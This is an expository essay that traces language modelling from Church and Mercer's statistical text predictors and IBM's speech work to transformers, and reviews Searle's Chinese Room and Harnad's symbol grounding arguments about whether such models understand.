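# Language models and understanding: from Church and Mercer's text predictor to the dispute over large language models

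## What Church and Mercer meant by a language model

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to strings of words, or to the next word given the words before it. Engineers built early ones to help machines transcribe speech, and for decades few people outside computational linguistics had heard the term. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are language models in the same sense. They are neural networks with very many parameters. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually train them further for other purposes. Because they answer questions, write programs and hold conversations, people now ask whether they understand language.

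That question combines three others. The first is whether a sentence the model prints, such as "the bridge is closed", means anything or only looks like a sentence that does. The second is whether anything inside the network represents the bridge or the river, and whether the network uses that representation to produce its answer. The third is whether the model as a whole understands its input and output. These questions can have different answers. The sentences in a French phrasebook mean something, but the phrasebook doesn't understand French. Numbers in a weather simulation represent air pressure over the Atlantic, but few people would say the simulation understands storms.

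In 1993 Kenneth Church, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Robert Mercer, of IBM, described a revival of statistical methods in the study of language. Their survey, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. They treated language models as tools for recognising what somebody had said or written, and left "understanding" to a rival approach.

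They called it a revival because the methods had been popular before. In the 1950s linguists commonly classified words by the words that occur near them as well as by their meaning. Zellig Harris made this a principle of American linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, and in Britain J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Others have since developed Firth's idea into a theory of meaning, but Church and Mercer treated it mainly as a reason to count words. Interest faded after Noam Chomsky criticized word statistics in 1957 and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early neural networks in 1969. It returned as computers got faster and more text became available. Around 1983 a collection of one million words was considered large, but ten years later many laboratories had hundreds of millions.

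### Speech recognition with and without understanding

Speech sounds are a poor guide to words. English speakers pronounce the *t* of "Tom", "butter" and "bottle" in three different ways, and in many American dialects "writer" and "rider" are nearly identical. If someone says "Joe is a rider of novels", listeners hear "writer". They can do this, according to Church and Mercer, because they know what the speaker is likely to say, so a machine needs some substitute for that knowledge.

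In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA, later DARPA, started a six-year project in Speech Understanding. Its researchers wanted the machine to work out a speaker's message from grammar, meaning and context, and then use the message to determine which words the speaker must have used. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman named its system HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean".

IBM set up a speech group in 1972 at Yorktown Heights, New York, around a working recogniser from the company's laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina. The Raleigh system first used elaborate hand-tuned rules to turn sound into phoneme-like labels, a hundred a second. This stage often missed short sounds, split long ones and mislabelled others. The system then searched a small artificial grammar for the word sequence that best fitted the labels, using bonuses and penalties also set by hand. It got 35% of its test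 sentences right.

The Yorktown group replaced the bonuses and penalties with probabilities estimated from recordings. It used hidden Markov models, which describe speech as a series of steps between unseen states, where each step has some probability of producing a given label. A training procedure adjusts those probabilities until they fit the recordings. With a training set of 200, the system got 77 of 100 test sentences right, and with larger sets it got 82 or 83. Two members of the group had spent several weeks preparing the starting values. With those values and no training, the search ran so slowly that the system got through only ten sentences, two of them correctly.

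Then the group began removing expert knowledge from the system. It dropped the rules of phonology and allowed each word only one pronunciation, and the system scored 75% after training. The group also dropped the pronouncing dictionary and treated each word's spelling as its pronunciation, so that "through" began with something like "tuh huh ruh". This version still scored 43%, better than the original system with all its expert knowledge. By the summer of 1977, when training had replaced the labelling rules too, the system got 95% of sentences and 99.4% of words right.

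These figures are weaker evidence against "understanding" than they look, because they compare IBM's trained system with IBM's own hand-tuned one. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, recalled in a retrospective, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), that IBM attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete, so the rival approaches were never tested on the same sentences. IBM's first task also used sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol," which gave a machine little to understand. Because the grammar was artificial, the group knew the exact probability of every sentence and did not need to estimate it from text. The gain from 35% to 83% therefore came from better modelling of sound. It showed that values learned from data worked better than values set by experts, but the contest between word statistics and the analysis of meaning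 came later.

### The noisy channel

IBM took its framework from Claude Shannon, whose theory of communication, published in 1948, dealt with messages sent over an imperfect line such as a telephone wire. Imagine a good text *I* going into a channel and a corrupted text *O* coming out. The channel might be a scanner that misreads letters, a careless typist or the front end of a speech recogniser. The receiver has only *O* and wants the most probable *I*, the one for which Pr(*I* | *O*), the probability of *I* given *O*, is highest. Bayes' theorem rewrites that quantity:

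Pr(*I* | *O*) = Pr(*I*) × Pr(*O* | *I*) / Pr(*O*)

The output *O* is already in hand, so Pr(*O*) is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which one wins. Without it, the rule is

best *I* = argmax Pr(*I*) × Pr(*O* | *I*)

where "argmax" means the *I* that makes the product largest. The factor Pr(*O* | *I*) describes the channel, that is, how likely this particular corruption is if that was the message. The factor Pr(*I*) describes the messages: how likely anyone is to produce that text in the first place. A model of Pr(*I*) is a language model.

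Church and Mercer illustrate the rule with a scanner that cannot easily distinguish "form" from "farm". The context is "pure … of", and the scanner outputs "farm". They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

| Candidate text | Language model: how often people write it | Channel: chance that the scanner reports "farm" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure form of | 1,000 in a billion | 0.02 | 20 in a billion |
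| pure farm of | 1 in a billion | 0.95 | 0.95 in a billion |

The scanner's report gives odds of almost 50 to 1 for "farm". The language model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for "form", and multiplying the two gives about 21 to 1 for "form". A grammar would not have helped, since both words are nouns and both phrases are well formed. The choice depends on a habit of English, like saying "strong tea" but "powerful computers", and the calculation uses no information about what a farm is.

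The term came from IBM. In a footnote, Jelinek says that the group "invented" both "acoustic model", for the channel side, and "language model", for the other side. Elsewhere he defines the language model probability as the chance that the user "will wish to utter" the words, though the usual way to estimate it was to count words in text.

Jelinek's group at IBM also used the term broadly. According to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, they meant everything that affects the probability of a word sequence, including grammar, meaning, the course of a discourse and even who is speaking. The formula includes Pr(*I*) but doesn't limit how much knowledge of language or the world can be used to estimate it. In practice, engineers estimated it with very simple models.

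### The trigram model

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given all the words before it. That much is exact. The difficulty is that most long strings of words have never occurred before, so nobody can count what follows them. Around 1978 IBM moved from artificial grammars to real office correspondence and needed an estimate. One of the linguists on loan to the group had promised to "just make a little grammar", and never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, an IBM computer scientist, the group settled on trigrams. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it:

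Pr(word | all earlier words) ≈ Pr(word | previous two words)

The right-hand side can be estimated from two counts. The probability of "to" after "we need" is the number of times "we need to" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "we need" occurs. This fails when an acceptable sequence is missing from the text, because its estimated probability is zero and the recogniser can never choose it. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reports that even after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the three-word sequences in new articles from the same source had not appeared before. To fix this, the IBM group blended the three-word frequency with the two-word and one-word frequencies, so that every word in the vocabulary kept some probability.

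To show what such a model can do, Church and Mercer used a sentence from Jelinek's work, beginning "We need to resolve all of the important issues". The sentence came from a 90-million-word collection of IBM office letters. At each point in the sentence, the model ranked all the possible next words by likelihood, and the table gives the rank of the actual next word.

| Actual word | Rank | Words that the model rated as more likely |
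|---|---|---|
| We | 9 | The, This, One and five others |
| need | 7 | are, will, would and three others |
| to | 1 | none |
| resolve | 85 | have, know, do and others |
| all | 9 | the, this, these, problems and others |
| of | 2 | the |
| the | 1 | none |
| important | 657 | document, question, first and others |
| issues | 14 | thing, point, to and others |

For "We" and "need", the model uses all the available context, and no other model could do better with the same information. To predict "issues", it uses only the two preceding words, "the important". It ignores the verb "resolve", which would lead a reader to expect a problem of some sort. Even so, it ranks "issues" fourteenth in a vocabulary of thousands, because "important issues" is a stock phrase. Church and Mercer also noticed that, conveniently, the model best predicts little words such as "to" and "the", which are the shortest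 in speech and so the hardest to hear.

### Measuring prediction in bits

Rank lists are hard to compare across models, and Church and Mercer used a measure of Shannon's instead. If a model gives probability *p* to the character that comes next, the best code based on that model spends −log₂ *p* bits on it. A character with probability ½ costs one bit, and a character with probability 1/256 costs eight. The average cost over a long text is the cross entropy of the model:

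cross entropy ≈ −(1/*N*) × the sum of log₂ Pr(each character | the characters before it)

where *N* is the number of characters. Lower is better, and there is a floor. However good the model, the figure cannot go below the entropy of the text itself, the part that is unpredictable by any means. The text used for testing must also be separate from the text used for counting, or the model gets credit for having memorised the answers.

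Church and Mercer collected these figures for English:

| Model or code | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| ASCII, the standard computer code for characters | 8 |
| Shorter codes for commoner characters | 5 |
| The Unix program *compress* | 4.43 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.1 |
| Trigram model | 1.76 |
| People | 1.25 |

The last row comes from Shannon's guessing game, in which people saw part of a text and tried to guess the next letter. The trigram model did worse than they did by half a bit per character. It may have been better than the table suggests, because, according to a footnote, its figure covers an alphabet of 256 characters, while Shannon's players had 27 (the letters and the space). People may also have been better than the table suggests. According to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009), Shannon put the entropy of printed English between 0.6 and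 1.3 bits per letter, and the table's 1.25 is near the top of that range. A later experiment in which people bet on the next letter gave 1.25 to 1.35.

Researchers kept finding this gap, whatever its exact size. IBM ran similar experiments in the 1980s, and Rosenfeld sums up those and later ones by saying that people improve on a language model "easily, routinely and substantially", apparently by reasoning about language, the subject of the text and ordinary life. If that is right, prediction and understanding were never wholly separate, because some of the gap between the trigram model and a person was due to what people would call understanding.

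### Who did what to whom

Church and Mercer compare two traditions near the end of their discussion of entropy. The main rows of their comparison appear below.

| | Rationalism | Empiricism |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Chomsky, Minsky | Shannon, Skinner, Firth, Harris |
| Model | Competence model | Noisy channel model |
| Contexts of interest | Phrase structure | Strings of *n* words |
| Goals | Explanation; all the sentences of a language and only those | Description; the smallest prediction error |
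| Typical facts | Agreement; how question words move | Stock phrases and word associations |
| Applications | Understanding: who did what to whom | Recognition |

Church and Mercer used "understanding" in a narrow sense, to mean identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words and are about equally likely. A machine that takes dictation only has to get the words in the right order, but one that must answer "Who made the call?" needs the structure of the sentence to find the subject and the object. Church and Mercer did not discuss whether a machine that gets these roles right thereby grasps anything about nurses.

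Rosenfeld later put the same division in symbols, with *W* for the words of a sentence and *H* for its hidden structure, such as its parse or the senses of its words. Statistical language modelling mostly estimates Pr(*W*), and computational linguistics mostly estimates Pr(*H* | *W*), the probability of the structure given the words. Anyone with a good model of the joint probability, Pr(*W*, *H*), could derive both. Rosenfeld adds that this was usually not feasible, which on this account is why the two fields had divided the work.

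The rationalist column goes back to Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* of 1957 and the papers around it. Chomsky objected to n-gram models, which use a fixed run of *n* words, because grammar connects words that can be arbitrarily far apart. In "The keys that my brother left in the car are missing", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", eight words back. A trigram model predicts the verb from "the car", which is more often followed by "is". A model with a longer window can still fail in the same way when more words separate the subject from the verb.

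Some engineers of the time were encouraged by a theorem that seemed to show that n-grams of unlimited length capture all the information in a text. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) reconstructs Chomsky's reply that this may be true in the limit, but a real system has to stop at some small *n*, and even a very long table of word strings is a wasteful way to state a simple rule. Chomsky's stronger argument was about sentences nested inside one another. English has patterns such as "If S, then S" and "Either S, or S", where each S is a sentence that may contain another such pair. Matching every "if" with its "then" at any depth requires memory with no fixed limit, just as matching brackets does. Chomsky proved that no machine with a finite number of states can do it, and the proof covers hidden Markov models as well as n-grams. Church concedes that real texts rarely nest more than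 two or three levels deep, but still thinks the argument has merit, because a rule that allows any depth is probably simpler to state than one that stops at three. Chomsky concluded that a speaker's ability to produce and recognise grammatical sentences does not depend on statistical approximation.

Church and Mercer did not dispute the point about distance, but they answered that Chomsky's theory of competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, was also an approximation with gaps. Their example is "I see a bird". A good dictionary lists "I" and "a" as nouns (letters of the alphabet), "see" as a noun (the Holy See) and "bird" as a verb. A parser that does not use word frequencies cannot rule out the reading in which all four words are nouns, because English allows four nouns in a row, as in "city school committee meeting". Frequency counts solve this problem, because in the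 one-million-word Brown Corpus "I" is a pronoun 5,131 times out of 5,132 and "bird" is a noun 25 times out of 25. Such preferences alone settle about 90% of these choices, and the statistical taggers of the day labelled at least 95% of words correctly.

This is a strong defence of n-grams in engineering, but it replies to Chomsky by changing the subject from what speakers know to which approximation suits which task. Church and Mercer acknowledged this, writing that some tasks were probably more appropriate for Chomsky's approach and others for Shannon's.

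Church and Mercer made modest claims about the state of the field in 1993. They wrote that parsers seemed "right now" to be less useful than n-grams for predicting what a speaker would say, but more useful for working out who did what to whom. "Someday" parsers might capture part of the missing half bit. The ideal system would combine the strengths of both approaches, and they pointed to papers in the same issue that had started on this. One used word counts to decide whether "on the rack" belongs with the verb or with "the dress" in "She put the dress on the rack" and "She wanted the dress on the rack". They also said that IBM's attempt to translate French by treating it as English garbled in a noisy channel might fail for the reasons Chomsky and others had given in the 1950s. They did not argue that a statistical model can never understand, and their table can't settle that question because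 it only describes the tools of the time.

### How the field judged the bargain

The people who built the statistical systems often thought their systems left something out. Jelinek recalls that his group was "sure" a grammatical approach would beat its crude n-grams. In 1987 the group commissioned researchers at Lancaster University to parse a large collection of English sentences by hand, so it could learn such a grammar from data. Linguists did not welcome the group's work. When it submitted its first translation results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer replied that "the crude force of computers is not science."

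By 2000, language modellers had succeeded with n-gram models but were not satisfied with them. Rosenfeld observed that these models make no use of the fact that their material is language, and treat it as if it were a series of arbitrary symbols with no "intention or thought behind them". Rosenfeld suspected that the success of n-grams had held back better ideas, and repeated Jelinek's call to "put language back into language modeling". More text would not help much, since trigram models would probably stop improving after a few billion words. The models were also brittle. One built on a financial news wire did about half as well, by the usual measure, on a very similar wire from the same period. Nearly every model of the day also treated the vocabulary as a list of unrelated items, in which BANK was no closer to LOAN than to BRAZIL.

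In 2011 Church wrote that the statistical camp had wanted only "a seat at the table" and had ended up with nearly every seat. The field's main conference carried very few statistical papers in 1990 and, according to *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021), very few of any other kind ten years later. Church defended the original choice of statistical methods as pragmatic, because the field had worn itself out on problems such as long-distance dependencies, data had become plentiful, and it made sense to pick the "low hanging fruit". But Church warned that the easy problems would run out, and that students who had never heard Chomsky's objections would then have to rediscover them. Church half expected a return to rationalism in the 2010s, with translation systems making increasing use of linguistic structure.

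Researchers did move beyond the n-gram in those years. They still aimed to predict the next word, but they replaced the table of counts with a neural network.

### From the trigram to the large language model

*N-gram Language Models* identifies two problems with n-grams that neural networks solve. The number of quantities to estimate grows exponentially with the length of the window, so the window has to stay short. The model also can't apply its counts for one string of words to a different string, even if the two have similar meanings.

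A large language model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. One small open model, OLMo 2 1B, has 100,278 of them, and each covers a little under five characters on average. The network then replaces every token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so the network makes use of Firth's idea that a word is known by the company it keeps. BANK is now closer to LOAN than to BRAZIL, and what the network learns from sentences about one word carries over to words with similar embeddings.

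The embeddings pass through a transformer, a network with many layers. At each layer, and for each position in the text, the network computes how much weight to give to every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. A word can directly affect the prediction of a much later one as long as the whole text fits into the model's context, which may be many thousands of tokens long. In Chomsky's kind of sentence, for example, "keys" can directly affect the choice of "are". After the last layer, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. To write text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

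In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives real text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program computes −log of the probability given to the actual next token and changes all the parameters slightly to reduce this number. It then repeats the process with more text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained this way on up to nine trillion tokens. Training reduces the cross entropy shown in Church and Mercer's table, measured per token instead of per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, note that performance at Shannon's guessing game is essentially the training objective. After pretraining, most models go through post-training, which uses human ratings, checked answers or tasks to pursue aims other than predicting existing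 text.

Newer models have closed the half-bit gap with people, as far as anyone can compare the figures. Dividing a model's average bits per token by the average number of characters per token gives its bits per character, as *LLMZip* (2023) explains. By 2021 neural language models had reached 0.99 bits per character on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). That is below the 1.25 that Church and Mercer gave for people, but the texts and alphabets differ, and encyclopaedia articles are probably easier to predict than most prose. Scheibner and colleagues used a broad sample of web pages to test models that are small by current standards. With 100 characters of context, those models scored within Shannon's bounds.

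The same models kept predicting better as the context grew longer. A trigram model uses only the previous two words, so its cross entropy stops falling once the context is longer than that. Scheibner and colleagues found that the cross entropy of their four models was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or several pages of print, and showed no sign of levelling off on the web pages. They read this as evidence that English contains direct dependencies over such distances. They also consider the explanation that a longer context merely helps the model identify the kind of text more precisely, such as its topic. They calculate that, if so, very little uncertainty about each word could remain once the kind of text was known. In a model that they trained themselves, prediction from short contexts came close to its final level early in training, while prediction from long contexts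 improved much more slowly and was still improving through the rest of training.

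## The view that no program understands by handling symbols

Some philosophers think that no gain in prediction can bring a computer closer to understanding. They hold that a computer only rearranges symbols and has no access to what the symbols stand for. Their best-known argument, the Chinese Room, is older than large language models, and its author had a much simpler program in mind.

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of Schank's kind could correctly answer that he didn't, because it had a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story. In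 *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that it understood nothing.

### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. A second batch arrives, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "the script", the second "the story" and the third "the questions". They call the symbols he hands back "the answers" and the rules "the program".

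In time Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. He has everything a computer running the program would have, so a computer can't understand Chinese just by running it either.

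Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he held that the computer understood nothing at all, like his car and his adding machine.

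Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, numbered the premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They are rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.

It follows that a program by itself is neither a mind nor sufficient for one. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Searle uses the room to support. He also argues from a case in which he gets bored and decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading more correct than another, so in his view they have no meaning of their own.

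Many critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* repeats a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. The physical process of baking makes the cake, which a written recipe alone can't do. Searle answers that supporters of strong AI can't appeal to physics, because they think the same program would produce a mind on any hardware, even a machine built from beer cans and windmills. His answer is too quick, because on any hardware a program determines which states of the machine cause which others, and the critics think this organisation is what matters. Searle's three premises don't show that it isn't enough.

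### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A thought about a bridge has it, and so does the sentence "the bridge is closed". Searle holds that the thought has intrinsic, or original, intentionality because it is about the bridge in its own right. The sentence has only derived intentionality, because it is about the bridge only through people's use and interpretation of it. When someone types "2 plus 2 equals" and a computer prints "4", the numeral means four to the user and nothing to the computer. A chatbot's sentences could therefore mean something to readers, as a phrasebook's do, even if the chatbot understood none of them.

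Not everyone accepts the distinction. Daniel Dennett thinks that all intentionality is derived, including people's own, because crediting someone with a belief is only a way of predicting what they will do. Others think that some things are about their causes whether or not anybody interprets them. A photograph of Alan Turing, for example, is of Turing even if the viewer takes it for somebody else. If this view is right, states inside a computer could be about things in the world without anyone assigning them a meaning.

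Searle traces intrinsic intentionality to biology. He argues that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, much as an electric motor must match a petrol engine's output to drive a car as fast. He leaves open whether something other than living tissue, such as silicon, could have these powers, but he denies that running a program is enough to cause a mind. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet and a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza, and he sees no reason why simulated understanding should be real understanding.

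Whether the comparison holds depends on what sort of thing understanding is. A simulated storm contains no water, but a simulated chess player makes moves that win or lose real games. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that understanding is like the chess, and that the brain's power to produce it lies in patterns of connection that process information. Searle never specifies which of the brain's powers he means, except that they produce mental states. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described an odd consequence of Searle's account. If surgeons replaced a person's brain cells one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, the person would go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it.

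### Three replies

In his 1980 paper, Searle answered the objections he had met when presenting the example at several universities. Some people at Berkeley agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese but said that the whole system does, meaning the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the symbols. Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers.

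This answer has a gap because a person can contain a process without having access to what it does. Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that modules in the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. David Cole argues that if someone asks the room in Chinese where it lives and what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's. Any mind that understands those questions has different memories and beliefs from his, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about that mind. Neither argument shows that the room understands. The main reason to think it does is that its answers are good, and Searle can fairly ask why that should be enough.

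A group at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a television camera to see with and limbs to move, so that its symbols would have causal links to the world. Searle thought this conceded his main point, that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and goes on matching shapes. Jerry Fodor, who agreed with Searle that a program isn't enough on its own, objected that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link, and that another kind might still work.

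The brain simulator reply came from Berkeley and MIT. Its supporters imagined a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker following a story. In response, Searle imagined the man operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned the right ones, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would. He thinks such a program copies the pattern of the firings but not the power of real neurons to produce thoughts.

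By this stage the argument rests much more on intuition than it did at the start. In the original room, Searle could appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese, which is about as secure as such evidence gets, though some suggest that he might understand Chinese without being aware of it. With the pipes, he relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. A similar feeling would suggest that brains can't understand either, since no single neuron understands Chinese and the chemicals that pass between neurons are meaningless in themselves. Ned Block wrote in 1980 that Searle's argument depended on "intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that such intuitions can be overruled.

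The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the same point with an analogy. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle answered that physics explains light by its causes, while 0s and 1s have no physical powers to discover. That is true of 0s and 1s in the abstract, but his critics are talking about running machines, which do have physical powers.

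### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, but the rules a large language model follows come from training. To run such a model in the Chinese Room, the man would need a book of numbers instead of a book of rules about symbols. Even for the small Llama 3.2 1B, he would have to do about 1.2 billion multiplications, roughly one per parameter, to produce a single token. At one multiplication a second, without breaks, that would take about 39 years.

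The man wouldn't learn any Chinese in those years, and for Searle this is what matters. In 1990 he extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network. One machine can compute, step by step, anything that they compute together, so he thought the change of design made no difference. On his premises, training doesn't help either, because a training program is also a program, and the man could carry out its steps by hand.

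Learned rules do affect some related claims. Searle wrote that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. The programmers of a language model supply no rules about hamburgers, so any derived meaning in its sentences must depend a good deal on the people who wrote the training text. Learning matters more in Fred Dretske's theory, in which a state gets its content from the right kind of history. Dretske thought that most machines lacked such a history, but a system that acquired its states by learning might have one.

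Large language models also differ from Schank's programs in how they store information. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that these models represent information as lists of numbers, and that neither their design nor their training explicitly encourages them to handle symbols internally. This difference would matter to someone who objects only to hand-written symbolic programs, but Searle objects to computation of any kind.

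Searle's thought experiment has become less fanciful. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed it as useless, arguing that a program able to hold such a conversation was close to science fiction. Fluent programs now exist, but they can't refute Searle, who assumed perfect answers from the start. What the programs output about themselves doesn't settle the question either, because a model trained on what people have written about understanding can produce text that claims it or denies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT, when asked in 2024, first answered that it understood English words and later that it lacked genuine comprehension.

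### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted the Chinese Room argument against pure symbol systems and looked for what they lacked. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up the word for "zebra", finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes", looks those up and finds more characters, without ever discovering what any of them mean. Codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient languages, but they already had a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks a learner with neither could not do it, and he adds in a footnote that having the whole of Chinese literature would not help. A language model in pretraining is in a similar position to this learner.

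Harnad's solution is to connect some words to things through the senses. He separates telling things apart, such as seeing that two horses differ, from identifying them, such as calling an animal a horse and not a mule. He thinks people tell things apart by using internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the eye. These copies aren't enough to identify things, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A learner needs a detector that picks out the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples with corrections.

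The name "horse" then has a causal connection to horses. If "stripes" has one too, the learner can combine the two names to describe a zebra, and recognise a zebra on first seeing one. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the words used to describe the animal, and Harnad thinks the rest of the language can be built up in the same way.

One objection is that many categories, such as Wittgenstein's example of games, have no feature common to all their members. Harnad replies that people do sort things successfully by looking at them, so what they see must contain something that makes this possible, and that more abstract categories may rest on descriptions instead. The reply is reasonable for horses, but for a word like "justice" it requires a long chain of definitions that Harnad doesn't supply.

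Harnad and Searle both deny that a program confined to text understands, but they disagree about robots. Searle's claim covers every program, whoever or whatever wrote it, and adding a camera doesn't change it. Harnad's covers only systems whose words lack grounding. He would count a robot's words as grounded if it could identify and describe the things they refer to as well as a person can. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argues that Searle's thought experiment fails against such a robot. A program doesn't depend on what runs it, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. But seeing and moving are not programs, so he can't become the robot by following instructions. In Searle's own version of the robot case, he receives the camera's signals only after they have become symbols, so his failure to understand is evidence about only one part of the robot.

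### How few words need grounding

Harnad and several colleagues later used real dictionaries to find how many words a learner would have to know before they could learn the rest from definitions. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) treats a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. A grounding set is any set of words that would let a learner work out all the others by looking them up in the right order. The whole dictionary is trivially a grounding set, so the aim is to find the smallest one.

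Circular definitions make this hard. If "good" is defined as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good", a learner must already know one of the words to learn the other. A grounding set must therefore include at least one word from every circle of definitions. The researchers remove the words that define no other word, then repeat this step on the remaining words until no more can be removed. This leaves a Kernel of about a tenth of the dictionary. The Kernel is a grounding set, but the smallest grounding sets contain only about 1% of the dictionary, or around 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000.

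There are many different smallest sets, so the result doesn't identify 500 basic words that everybody must learn first. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) reports that some of their members belong to the Kernel's Core, a large group of words that all lead to one another through their definitions, and others to smaller groups around it. A follow-up, *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025), notes that the earlier studies used only the first definition of each word, although many words have several. Full dictionaries are also often too large for a computer to find a smallest set in a reasonable time.

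The 1% figure supports both sides. It suggests that once a few hundred words have meaning, language can supply the meanings of nearly all the others, which makes it less surprising that a system trained on text does so well. But it doesn't solve Harnad's problem, because definitions can't supply the meanings of the first few hundred. The calculation can't show that those meanings must come from the senses. A dictionary also doesn't represent everything in a large body of text, which includes how people use words when they aren't defining them.

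### Harnad on ChatGPT

Harnad's 1990 paper exempted neural networks from the grounding problem, as long as they weren't meant to be symbol systems. He had in mind networks that learn to recognise objects. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that an analogous problem arises for networks trained only on text, and Harnad agrees. In *Language Writ Large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, he holds that ChatGPT doesn't understand, because nothing connects its words directly to what they refer to. He adds that nobody understands how it does so much without that connection.

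In 1990 Harnad treated the stupid mistakes of AI programs as symptoms of missing grounding. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, then answer as if a telephone stopped existing once somebody hung up and left the room. By 2024 he was trying to explain why a system without grounding performed so well. He offered what he called hunches about language at a very large scale, such as the idea that sentences may in some way resemble what they describe. These are proposals for research, meant to explain the performance without crediting the system with understanding.

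Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same performance. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already have an elementary kind of grounding, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world. Researchers can test that claim to some extent by finding out what models learn about the world from text. Harnad's further requirement is much harder to test.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

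For Harnad, understanding is partly the ability to do things, and he grants that GPT-4 has this ability "to an astounding extent". But understanding is also partly a feeling. It feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, and he thinks GPT-4 has no such feeling. Grounding might not supply it, because even if a robot could do everything that people do, it would remain unclear how or why it felt anything.

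Searle also came to focus on consciousness. His 1980 argument was about understanding, but in 2010 he described it as showing that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or intentionality. He also came to hold that intentional states must at least be capable of becoming conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument doesn't directly support this change in focus.

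The room does give the view some appeal. The man's answers in English and Chinese are equally good, but he notices an enormous difference between them. Only he can experience this difference, and it is natural to think that understanding consists in it. The philosopher Terry Horgan takes this to be the real lesson of the thought experiment.

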